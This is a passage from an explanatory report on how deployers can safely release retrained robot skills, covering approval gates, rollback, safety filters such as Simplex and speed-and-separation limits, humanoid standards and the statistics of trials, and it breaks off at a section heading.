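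The gate stopped all twelve damaged versions. Qin and colleagues say this was close to guaranteed, because they chose an amount of noise that would make the damage clearly larger than the gate's tolerance. The damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of the reward, and the tolerance was 10%. The experiment confirms that the gate works on large losses, but it doesn't show what would happen with a candidate that is 8% or 12% worse.

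The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers had not altered. The rate was 0% in two runs, 40% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse, and the researchers had no independent way to tell which candidates were good. But a deployer who installs such a gate can't easily predict whether it will reject none of the ordinary updates or half of them.

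The researchers also tried rollback without a gate. Every candidate went straight into service, and a monitor restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The monitor rolled back nine of the twelve damaged versions and none of the undamaged ones. The three it missed were all in the same run, with losses of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, below the 15% threshold.

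In a follow-up test with different amounts of noise, the monitor never reacted to mild damage, even in a run where the damage reduced the reward by an average of 12.7%. Anyone who uses such a monitor accepts losses below its threshold. The more serious misses are likely to occur when the damage is close to the threshold, because whether the monitor reacts there depends on chance.

The monitor's moving baseline also lets small losses add up unnoticed. If every version were 5% worse than the one before, each would be only 9.75% below the median of its three predecessors, and the monitor would never react. The monitor therefore needs a fixed reference version, just as the tests in a plan approved in advance do.

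These results favour using a gate first and a monitor second, as the paper recommends. The gate checks a candidate before it does any work, while the monitor can react only after performance has dropped. In the runs without a gate, reward fell by an average of 17.6% in the rounds with damaged versions, even though the monitor usually reversed the change afterwards. Both mechanisms measured only reward, which does not account for danger to people.

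### What shadow running cannot show

In shadow running, the candidate version sees the real bin but can't move the arm. This seems to provide realistic evidence without risk, but the candidate's inability to move the arm also limits what anyone can learn from the test.

Suppose the incumbent approaches an item from above, while the candidate would approach from the left. The incumbent controls the arm, so the next camera image shows the gripper above the item. As with stored recordings, only the candidate's first reaction is part of its own attempt, because after that it responds to situations the incumbent created.

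Shadow running therefore can't test anything that depends on the candidate's own actions. It can't show whether the candidate's grip would hold a slippery bag, how hard its fingers would press, or whether its small errors would add up. It also can't show whether lift could take over from the position in which the candidate would leave the item, or how workers would react to the candidate's movements.

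A difference between the two versions is also hard to interpret. A better candidate has to act differently from the incumbent somewhere, so disagreement may indicate improvement. In other cases, a one-millimetre difference at the moment of contact decides whether the grasp works. A program that measures only the distance between two commands can't distinguish these cases.

Shadow running can still reveal faults that are visible without contact, such as the candidate crashing, responding too slowly on the robot's own computer, depending on a missing sensor, or issuing commands outside the permitted limits. It also exposes the candidate to real lighting and clutter, which a test bench may lack.

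The pipeline in *Governed Capability Evolution* goes further by running the shadow version in a parallel simulator, where the candidate's actions can have simulated consequences. But if the simulator models a soft bag badly, the candidate's success with that bag is weak evidence that it can handle a real one, so the candidate eventually has to be tested on the real arm.

### Trying a candidate on real tasks with the incumbent in reserve

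*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that lets a candidate version act while the current version stays available. A language model writes short programs that direct a robot arm. The programs can use scripted motions or call a learned policy with an instruction such as "pick up the coffee cup". The system saves the steps that succeeded, even from attempts that failed overall, and sometimes fine-tunes the policy on them.

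Each candidate then gets a trial period of up to 25 attempts at the task. For the skills the update should improve, the language model tries the candidate first. If the candidate fails, the incumbent or a scripted motion can complete the task.

Let b be the recent rate of task success with the incumbent, and succ(W) the rate during the trial period W. For a skill s that an earlier update targeted, let r_inc(s) and r_c(s) be the shares of calls that the incumbent and the candidate finish. The system can adopt the candidate only if

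succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1, and r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1 for each earlier skill with enough data.

The candidate must meet the condition on earlier skills because each candidate is trained afresh from the original pretrained model and may lose something a previous update added, even though it learns from all the data collected so far. A language model also reviews the records to judge whether the candidate achieved the skills the update was for. This review matters because the incumbent's rescues count towards task success, so a candidate could fail repeatedly without lowering succ(W) much. If the candidate fails any of these tests, the incumbent stays in service.

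The protection for earlier skills has several gaps. The system checks a skill only if the candidate received at least five calls for it and the incumbent has a record to compare against. A call can count as finished just because the arm stopped moving. The list of protected skills also starts empty and grows only when the system adopts an update, so it doesn't include everything the original model could do. In the simulated experiments, only one of the twelve candidates followed an earlier adoption on the same task. The protection had at most one chance to catch the loss of an earlier skill, so the results provide almost no evidence of how well it works.

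Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that checking updates is worthwhile. On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of new trials, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a fixed policy and 65.8% for a version that retrained every 30 attempts and installed each result unchecked. Robo-COP rejected five of its twelve candidate updates. The system also chose when to train, while the unchecked version followed a fixed schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Robo-COP's rule for accepting updates.

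Results varied widely between tasks. Six tasks ended with an adopted update, and on three of them Robo-COP did worse than the system with the unchanged policy. At taking bananas out of a bin, it succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 90% for the unchanged policy. At sorting blocks, it succeeded in 60%, compared with 6%. Without the block-sorting task, the average gain falls from 9 percentage points to 4. Each method had only one learning run per task, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, an update can evidently pass the rule and make the robot perform worse than it would have with its unchanged policy.

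The researchers also tested three tasks on a real arm, with 20 final trials each. Average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from one task, where successes rose from 7 in 20 to 14. On another task, the rule rejected the candidate and success stayed at 40%. On the third, the system skipped training. When the researchers forced an update on that task and installed it unchecked, success fell from 40% to 20%. There were few trials, but this is the only one of the three studies to run trials on a real robot.

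Trials on real tasks needn't reduce output. Across 100 simulated working attempts per task, including the trial periods, Robo-COP succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the system with the unchanged policy. But a dropped cup in a laboratory does little harm, and a person resets the scene afterwards. The conditions for adoption don't measure force or speed, so a similar trial beside warehouse workers would need separate limits on both.

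### When going back does not help

Rollback makes a staged release much less risky if the old version still works. In the PyBullet experiments, Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot after activation with sensor noise, slow motors, a different mix of objects, or all three at once. Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of cases (79.8% in the paper's abstract, 79.6% in its results), and the rate varied little between the kinds of disturbance.

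One failure in five is a lot for a final safeguard, and rolling back would probably be harder on a physical robot. According to the paper, its simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. When the monitor reacts, a real arm may be holding a carton over a walkway or have its fingers inside a torn bag. Somebody has to design a way to bring the arm to a safe position before the old skill takes over.

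The old version may also no longer suit the site because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the environment may have changed since its weights were trained. After the change to a suction cup, for example, the previous grasp skill is useless. A gradual change, such as a shift from boxes to soft bags, is harder to notice. Performance falls as if the latest version were at fault, and the monitor triggers a rollback to one that handles bags even worse. In a fleet, the deployer can check for this by leaving the old version on some robots. If they get worse too, the cause is probably the site.

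By the time engineers roll back a skill, other parts of the robot may have adapted to the new version. If engineers have retrained the lift skill to suit how the new grasp skill holds items, restoring the old grasp skill creates a combination that nobody has tested. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, restoring an earlier version left part of the training program's performance history unchanged, so later comparisons could refer to a version no longer in use.

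Robo-COP has a similar problem with its written notes. While a candidate is on trial, the language model may record that the learned policy fails at grasping and that scripted motion works better. If the robot then returns to the incumbent, that advice would steer it away from a policy that may grasp well. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the system mark such notes as unverified each time a candidate is adopted or refused, so that it can test them again. Rolling back the skills, settings and notes together, to the last set that worked, is probably safest.

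Even a perfect rollback only prevents further harm, so how much it protects people depends on how quickly somebody detects the fault and how bad the first incident is. If the first sign of a fault could be a serious injury, a deployer shouldn't accept weaker evidence before release just because it can roll the update back.

### Version records and signed updates

Rolling back also requires a copy of the old version and a reliable way to identify it. The version record in *Governed Capability Evolution* lists each candidate's name, version number and parent version, its permissions, the environments it may run in, its check and test results, and the dates and outcomes of its activations and rollbacks. A separate entry for each rollback records what triggered it, how long it took, and whether the robot recovered.

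The record includes a hash (a short code computed from a file) of the skill's interface description. The published list doesn't include a hash of the weights, so two fine-tuned versions with the same interface description would have the same hash.

A deployer using a hosted model has no copy of the old weights, so it can roll back only while the maker still offers them. A deployer that relies on rollback should get the maker to commit in writing to keeping each earlier version available for a set period.

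Signed updates let a robot detect tampering. The maker signs each file digitally with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key before it loads the weights. A valid signature confirms that the file came from the holder of the key and has not been altered since. It does not show that the skill is safe, because a maker can sign a bad version.

Security measures can also prevent rollback. Many update systems block older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a validly signed version with a known weakness. If a robot applies this rule strictly, it can't return to the version it ran before the update. One solution is for the maker to sign a short list of earlier versions that robots may still install, and to remove a version when somebody finds a security problem in it.

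UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates, requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. It also requires that a vehicle can restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. The second requirement covers faulty installations, but with learned skills the more likely problem is a version that installs correctly and then drives badly.

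### A release that Tesla withdrew

On 23 October 2021, Tesla began sending version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, over the air to drivers in a limited early-access programme. According to Tesla's safety recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (recall 21V-846), drivers soon reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. A communication fault between two chips in the car's computer could produce wrong values for the speed of other vehicles.

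Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and returned cars to an earlier one. It began releasing a corrected version on 25 October, and by 29 October more than 99.8% of the 11,704 affected cars had it. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions.

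This rollback worked because the limited programme kept the version out of most Tesla cars, the fault was obvious enough for drivers to report it at once, and the previous version still suited the same cars and roads. Tesla could also identify the affected cars and reach them remotely. A warehouse robot might have none of these advantages, particularly if its new grasp skill fails rarely and nobody is watching when it does.

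The case also shows that a staged release can endanger people who had not agreed to test anything, such as those behind a car that brakes suddenly. Each car at least had a driver who was supposed to supervise it and could take over, but a worker who walks past a robot on its first day with a new skill may not know that it has changed.

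## Limiting the robot's actions whatever version is running

Approval and staged release both aim to keep a bad version from controlling the robot. Some engineers assume that a bad version will eventually get through, so they put a separate layer between the skills and the motors. They set the layer's limits for the site and don't change it when a skill changes. If the layer works, a bad grasp skill reduces the warehouse's output somewhat, because the arm slows down, stops or misses, but the arm can't hit a worker hard.

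This view is attractive because nobody has to predict what retraining will do. Whether it works depends on what the layer can measure and whether the robot can still do its job within the limits.

### Simplex, a design for safe upgrades

The idea is older than learned skills. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design for upgrading control software while the machinery keeps running. The paper gives the example of a factory where researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

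Safety-critical systems of the time often ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority. Sha and colleagues call the resulting problem the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex gives the controllers different roles instead of having them vote. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler trusted controller that stands by, and a decision module that switches to the trusted one when a command could lead to unsafe behaviour.

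Let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the machine is in state x and receives command u. The decision module passes on a command from the high-performance controller only if

f(x, u) ∈ R.

Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. If the machine starts in R, every permitted command keeps it there, and so does the trusted controller, so it never leaves R. The argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so it holds for a neural network with any weights, and for the next version too, provided that the engineers have f and R right.

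Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to change the control software and insert bugs while it ran, and reported that these changes could improve control but not make it worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors. Both systems are much easier to describe with equations than a bin of soft bags next to a walkway, so R is harder to calculate for the warehouse robot.

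Engineers also have to decide what happens after the trusted controller takes over. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), it keeps control forever. That wouldn't work for a robot that has to pause whenever somebody walks past, and newer designs hand control back once the system is safe and stable.

### Safety functions on industrial robots

Industrial robots already have a simple form of this protection. In a *protective stop*, the safety controller halts the arm in an orderly way and keeps its place in the program, so work can resume once the cause is gone. The stop serves as the trusted controller, and other safety functions determine when the arm must stop.

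*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps a moving robot away from people. The arm must have stopped completely before anybody can touch it. Let v be the arm's speed, w the speed of an approaching worker, t the robot's reaction time and a its braking deceleration. The arm needs v/a seconds to brake, so it has to start reacting when the worker is still at least this far away:

d = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a).

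Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², while a worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Before the arm stops, the worker covers 48 cm and the arm covers 20 cm, so d is 68 cm plus an allowance for sensor error.

*Power and force limiting* lets the robot touch a person, but only gently. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies it by limiting the robot's kinetic energy at the moment of contact. The limit depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool, and whether the person can move away. The speeds in the last column are based on an invented figure of 3 kg for the effective mass of the arm's moving parts.

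| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed at 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that can move away | 0.265 joules | 42 cm/s |
| Hand trapped against something | 0.014 joules | 10 cm/s |
| Fork touching the eye area, head free to move | 0.001 joules | 3 cm/s |

Makers can have such functions certified separately from any skill. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a testing company had certified its MR-1 arm, which adjusts its speed to nearby objects and works without a fence. Mantis says all the arm's safety functions reach performance level d, which in the standard ISO 13849-1 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. No deployer could run enough trials of a new grasp skill to demonstrate a failure rate that low.

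### Filters that adjust the skill's commands

A stop interrupts the work, so researchers have developed action filters that try to change a skill's command only as much as safety requires. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, a number h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to a forbidden zone. At each step, the filter finds the command u closest to the skill's own command that satisfies

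h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If γ is 0.2, the arm may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance in one step, so it slows as it gets closer.

Even a small correction can make a learned skill fail. If the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a worker, the camera records a view that the skill's training data may not have included, and the next command can be wrong. Römer and colleagues therefore built a filter that changes the arm's speed but not its path. Many times a second, the filter calculates everywhere the person could be in the next few moments. It lets the arm continue only if it could take its next step and still brake in time. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

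They tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand, and put food into a mouth with a fork (the trials they counted used a printed face). Without the filter, the learned policies succeeded in 79% of attempts but broke a safety limit in every one, and were in violation 56% of the time. With it, they succeeded in 80% and never broke a limit. On the sorting task, a filter based on a control barrier function succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 80% for the new filter.

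The simulated results are less favourable than the paper's conclusion suggests. Across three tasks, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 91% of attempts and the filtered policy in 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule. Most of this loss came from a different method of converting the policy's commands into joint movements, which the filter requires. That method cut success to 70% before any safety stop. Römer and colleagues compare the filtered results with that 70% and find no significant loss. But a deployer who installs the filter must also use the new conversion, so 91% is the fairer baseline.

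The filter also works well because the researchers gave the skill camera images and joint angles but no speed readings, so that slowing the arm would not give it unfamiliar inputs. If a later version took speed as an input, the filter should protect people as well as before, but the skill might fail whenever the filter slowed the arm. The deployer therefore needs to test each new version with the safety layer switched on, even if the layer itself hasn't changed.

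### The filter that stopped the robot

In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues report what can happen when nobody checks whether the robot still works. Their filter had four rules: a speed cap, the edges of the workspace, a forbidden zone, and a rule labeled a force limit in the settings. For each of six tasks, they ran 50 simulated episodes with the filter on and 50 with it off, and inserted unsafe commands.

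| Task | Violations, filter off | Violations, filter on | Reduction | Actions discarded | Success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
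| Two-arm peg in hole | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

On the five single-arm tasks, the filter kept violations low by replacing most of the robot's commands with zeros, so the arm barely moved.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Five tasks had no successes even without the filter, and four of those ran on untrained networks. The sixth task's 2% success rate is one success in 50 episodes. The share of discarded actions is much better evidence of what went wrong, because no skill can finish a task if the filter discards at least three-quarters of its actions.

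The main cause was the forbidden zone. Somebody had set it as a square 10 cm wide at the centre of the workspace, and the filter added an 8 cm safety margin on every side. The resulting 26 cm square covered an area the arm had to cross to do its work. The rule checked only horizontal position, so the zone extended to every height. It also ignored the direction of movement, so it discarded commands that would have moved the arm out of the zone.

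Qin and colleagues found a second fault in the code of an earlier experiment. The evaluation program looked up the gripper's position under a name that the simulator software never filled in. The lookup failed, so the program used the default position (0, 0, 0), the origin of the coordinate system. The origin lay inside the forbidden zone, so the filter blocked every command wherever the arm really was. The results in the table come from a later run with correct positions, in which the badly placed zone alone was still enough to stop the robot.

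The poor result on the two-arm task had another cause. The filter checked only the first arm's position, so it missed unsafe commands to the second. The "force limit" was also misnamed, since it compared the size of a movement command with a threshold in newtons and never used a contact force measurement.

The earlier experiment recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. A robot that never moves gets an almost perfect score on those measures. Qin and colleagues conclude that an acceptance test needs evidence both that the filter acted and that the system still works. They suggest two checks that would have caught the faults. The filter should let through a movement already known to be good, and the position it receives should match the one the simulator reports.

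It also helps to measure safety and task completion together. Römer and colleagues report the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task and stayed within its limits throughout, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a similar measure for collisions. A robot that doesn't move scores zero on both measures. For the warehouse, a sensible acceptance test would run the packing task with the current skill and the filter on, then, for each limit, send each arm a command that would break it, and check the result with separate sensors.

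Frequent stops reduce output and can also create a safety problem. If a new version makes the filter stop the robot fifty times in a shift, somebody may have to walk up to it each time to clear a jam. People are also tempted to loosen or bypass a safety device that keeps stopping the work. The deployer should therefore count the filter's interventions after every update and treat a sharp rise as a fault in the new version.

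### Hazards outside the limits

A filter on position and speed can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on either. A 2 kg carton dropped from 1.5 metres lands with about 29 joules of energy, more than 100 times the limit for a free hand. A filter set for a rubber suction cup would permit the same speed with a blade, unless somebody enters the new tool in its settings. The filter would also allow a robot to pack a bottle of solvent instead of a bottle of water, as long as it moved slowly.

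Researchers are trying to cover such hazards with filters that learn from camera images. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), three filters kept a robot arm from spilling, but two of them made it worse at its task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that are given their safety rule in words. These filters reduced collisions, but with the versions that worked from images, the robot still collided often on a grabbing task and a wiping task. With versions that received the exact positions of obstacles, it completed more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions.

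A learned filter is harder to keep fixed than a speed limit. Its makers may have to retrain it for new objects or lighting, and the new filter then raises the same questions as a new skill. Some filters also depend on the skill they are supposed to limit. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* distinguishes the object the robot should touch from obstacles by using the skill's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image most affect the skill's output. If retraining the skill shifted that attention to the wrong object, the filter could stop treating that object as an obstacle just as the robot moved towards it.

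Limiting each part separately may also fail to make the whole robot safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component its own Simplex layer does not guarantee properties of the complete system, because the components interact. For example, if an arm and the base it is mounted on are each limited to 0.5 m/s, they can together move the gripper towards a worker at 1 m/s.

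### Robots that fall when they stop

Everything so far assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which is often true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of a robot that has to balance. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid that loses power can fall over and crush someone. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

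The 1995 design by Sha and colleagues includes an optional safety controller for equipment that does not become safe by itself when something fails. For a humanoid, that controller has to make the robot keep its balance, step away from people or fall in a controlled way, so it is much more complicated than a brake and harder to prove correct.

A new arm skill can make it even harder to stop the robot safely. If an 80 kg humanoid holds a 10 kg carton 60 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by almost 7 cm. A stopping motion that works with empty hands might then tip the robot over, even if the arm stays within its own speed and force limits.

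International standards do not yet cover these robots in factories and warehouses. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. To fill this gap, ISO has begun consultation on a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, which covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on fitting such robots into particular applications, will follow.

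Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoids to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Until then, a company that updates a humanoid's skills has no ISO standard for what its fixed safety layer should do when the robot has to stop.

### When a skill update changes the limits

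The safety layer can stay the same across versions only while the assumptions behind its limits hold. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical faults can change how a machine moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. A skill update can have a similar effect if it changes what the robot carries, which tool it uses, or where it works.

| What the update introduces | What somebody has to review |
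|---|---|
| Heavier items | Braking distance, the separation distance, and which areas must stay clear in case of a drop |
| A new tool, or sharper items | The energy or speed limit for contact |
| Work in a new area | The forbidden zones, and whether the robot can still do its tasks around them |
| Deliberate contact with people, such as handing over an item | Whether to replace the no-contact rule with a limit on energy or force |
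| New postures or loads on a robot that balances | Whether the stopping motion still keeps it upright |

In the earlier example, a heavier carton might reduce the arm's braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s². The separation distance would have to rise from 68 to about 79 cm. If the limit stayed at 68 cm, the robot could still be moving when it reached the worker, even though the safety controller had worked as designed.

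Fine-tuning the grasp skill on more examples of the same items, with the same gripper and in the same place, would normally leave the limits unchanged. But new weights can change how the robot behaves, as in the earlier example where it swung cartons over a walkway. The deployer should therefore record where the robot moves and what it carries while testing the new version, to decide whether the update requires a review of the risk assessment under ISO 10218.

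The maker may ask for a looser limit because the new version needs more speed or force to reach its advertised success rate. The deployer should then treat the looser limit as a separate change to the safety layer, with its own evidence about what happens if the robot hits someone.

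## What trials can show about a new version

Deployers depend on trials whatever other protection they choose, because a force limit can't stop a new grasp skill from dropping cartons, and a promotion gate can only block a version whose faults appear in its tests. A practical number of trials can realistically show that a new version isn't much worse than the current one. It is much less realistic to expect trials to rule out small losses of performance or rare injuries.

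### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose packing succeeds in 90% of attempts with the incumbent grasp skill and would succeed in 85% with the candidate. The deployer runs the same number of trials with each version and compares the success rates. Chance alone will make them differ somewhat, so the deployer sets a threshold that two equally good versions would exceed only 5% of the time. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, the number of trials per version is roughly

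n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 540. At one minute per trial, testing both versions on this one task takes 18 hours. With only 100 trials per version, the deployer would have about a 28% chance of detecting the fall. Smaller falls take many more trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 90% to 87.5% takes about 2,000 trials per version.

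A test that finds no significant drop in success rate doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the current version, since the test may have had too few trials to detect a drop. A deployer who wants positive evidence should start by assuming that the candidate's success rate is at least 5 percentage points lower, and require the trials to rule this out. If both versions actually succeed 90% of the time, that takes about 450 trials per version. Ruling out a drop of 2 points or more takes about 2,800 per version.

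Robot researchers usually run few trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 per setting as typical, partly because a person has to reset the scene each time. The gate in *Evolving Skill Modules* ran only 30 episodes per version.

### Ruling out rare harm

If no harmful event occurs during testing, the deployer has to infer the risk from the number of trials completed. If a version causes harm in a share p of attempts, the probability of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000, this probability falls below 5% after about 3,000 trials. A deployer that completes 3,000 trials without harm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. If one harmful event occurs, the deployer needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

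At one minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which many companies could manage. But at one attempt a minute, a robot that causes harm once in 1,000 attempts would cause it about every 17 working hours, a rate no warehouse would accept for serious injuries. Mantis claims less than one dangerous failure per million hours for its safety functions. To show by trials alone that a skill meets that level, a company would have to run a single robot for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure.

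Trials can measure warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as excessive grip force or an item slipping before the robot releases it. These measurements make testing more informative, but someone still has to establish how often a slip leads to an injury.

### Paired starts and early stopping

Some starting states are difficult for any version. If the candidate happens to get more of them, it looks worse than it is. The deployer can reduce this source of error by running both versions from the same starting states.

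Suppose that in 8% of starting states the incumbent succeeds and the candidate fails, and in 3% the reverse happens (invented figures). The difference is still 5 points, but the versions give different results in only 11% of pairs. If their results were independent, with success rates of 90% and 85%, they would differ in 22%. Pairing therefore reduces the number of trials needed per version from about 540 to about 270. The saving depends on how accurately the same scene can be rebuilt. A simulator can rebuild it exactly, but a person can't easily arrange a pile of soft bags the same way twice.

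Engineers could also save trials by stopping once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this produces more false findings, because each look at the results is another opportunity for a convincing difference to appear by chance. When Snyder and colleagues applied a standard test repeatedly as simulated results arrived, its error rate rose above the intended 5%. The same problem occurs if engineers run 50 trials, find the result unclear and test again after 50 more.

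A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE. Let r₀ and r₁ be the scores, between 0 and 1, of the incumbent and the candidate in one pair of trials. The test keeps a measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test chooses before seeing that pair. If the candidate is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude, with a 5% error rate, that the candidate is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the candidate succeeds are enough if the reverse never happens, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. To test whether the candidate is less than 5 points worse, a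 deployer can add 0.05 to every difference r₁ − r₀.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded comparisons of two policies. On five real tasks, N-SCORE needed 286 trials, while a fixed plan of 50 trials per policy would have taken 500. On five simulated tasks, it needed 598 instead of 2,000. These savings come partly from giving credit for completed steps. When the researchers scored only success or failure, sequential tests saved 16–25% of the real trials and 25–35% of the simulated ones. Partial credit also changes what the deployer is measuring, since a candidate might complete more early steps without packing more orders.

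Sequential testing saves the most trials when one version is clearly better. In the 2025 study, a sequential test called STEP distinguished towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92% after about 20 trials each. But it couldn't distinguish 59% from 68%, or 68% from 76%, after 100 trials each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size would require about 500. A fine-tuned grasp skill will often be close to its predecessor, so a deployer should plan to run most of the allowed trials.

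Both methods assume that trials are independent and come from the same range of conditions. If engineers test the current version in the morning and the new one in the evening, they could mistake an effect of the light for a difference in skill. Alternating the versions largely avoids this.

### How accepted losses add up

As explained earlier, small losses add up if a gate compares each candidate only with the version before it. Let p₀ be the success rate of the first version and m the loss that the gate accepts against the current incumbent. Each new version then satisfies p_k ≥ p_(k−1) − m. After k updates, the only guarantee is

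p_k ≥ p₀ − km.

With a tolerance of 5 points per update, ten updates can lower the warehouse's success rate from 90% to 40%. With the 10% tolerance in *Evolving Skill Modules*, ten successive losses of 10% would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original reward.

This is a worst case, and makers normally retrain a skill to improve it. But gates compare measured success rates, which can differ from the true ones, so the true loss can be larger than the tolerance. If a gate uses 100 trials per version and allows a measured fall of up to 5 points, a new version with a true success rate of 80% has about a 16% chance of passing when the current version's true rate is 90%.

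If the gate also compares each candidate with a fixed reference version, as recommended earlier, the condition becomes p_k ≥ p₀ − m, which doesn't depend on the number of updates. The deployer has to keep the reference version and rerun it alongside each candidate, because old results may no longer reflect conditions at the site. If the gripper changes, the deployer needs a new reference version.

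A fixed reference can also become too lenient. If later updates raise success to 95%, a version that drops back to 85% would still pass against a reference of 90% with a 5-point tolerance. The deployer can raise the reference once new trials confirm an improvement, and should require a review before lowering it.

The risk of passing an unacceptable candidate also accumulates over repeated submissions. If each one has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 64%. This is a good reason to stop after a few failures, as in the earlier plan for the grasp skill, and find out what is going wrong.

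### Testing a version or testing a training recipe

All these calculations concern particular sets of weights, so they don't show what the same training method would produce if it were run again. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues trained their system three times on the two-arm peg-in-hole task, with the same configuration but different random seeds. The best success rates the three runs reached during training were 73.3%, 23.3% and 70.0%.

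The seeds controlled the networks' starting weights and the training algorithm's random choices, but not the simulator's noise or the placement of objects, so repeating a seed might not have reproduced the result. The spread shows how much the outcome can vary from all these sources of chance together.

More trials of each trained version would barely help to judge the recipe, because even perfect measurements would leave only three examples of what it produces. The three results have a mean of 55.6% and a standard deviation of 28 points, so a conventional 95% interval for the mean is about ±70 points, which covers nearly every possible success rate.

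Comparing two training recipes has a similar limit. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other. With four runs per recipe, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

The figures for individual runs also need caution because each is the best result from 20 rounds of 30 test episodes. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, its best round would still show about 67% on average. A maker that trains several candidates and picks the one with the highest score gets an inflated score for the same reason. It should run new trials of the chosen version before quoting a success rate.

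Variation between training runs matters much more when a plan is approved in advance than when the deployer tests the exact weights it will install. To support such a plan, a maker could train the skill ten or twenty times and report the worst results as well as the average.

### What simulation adds

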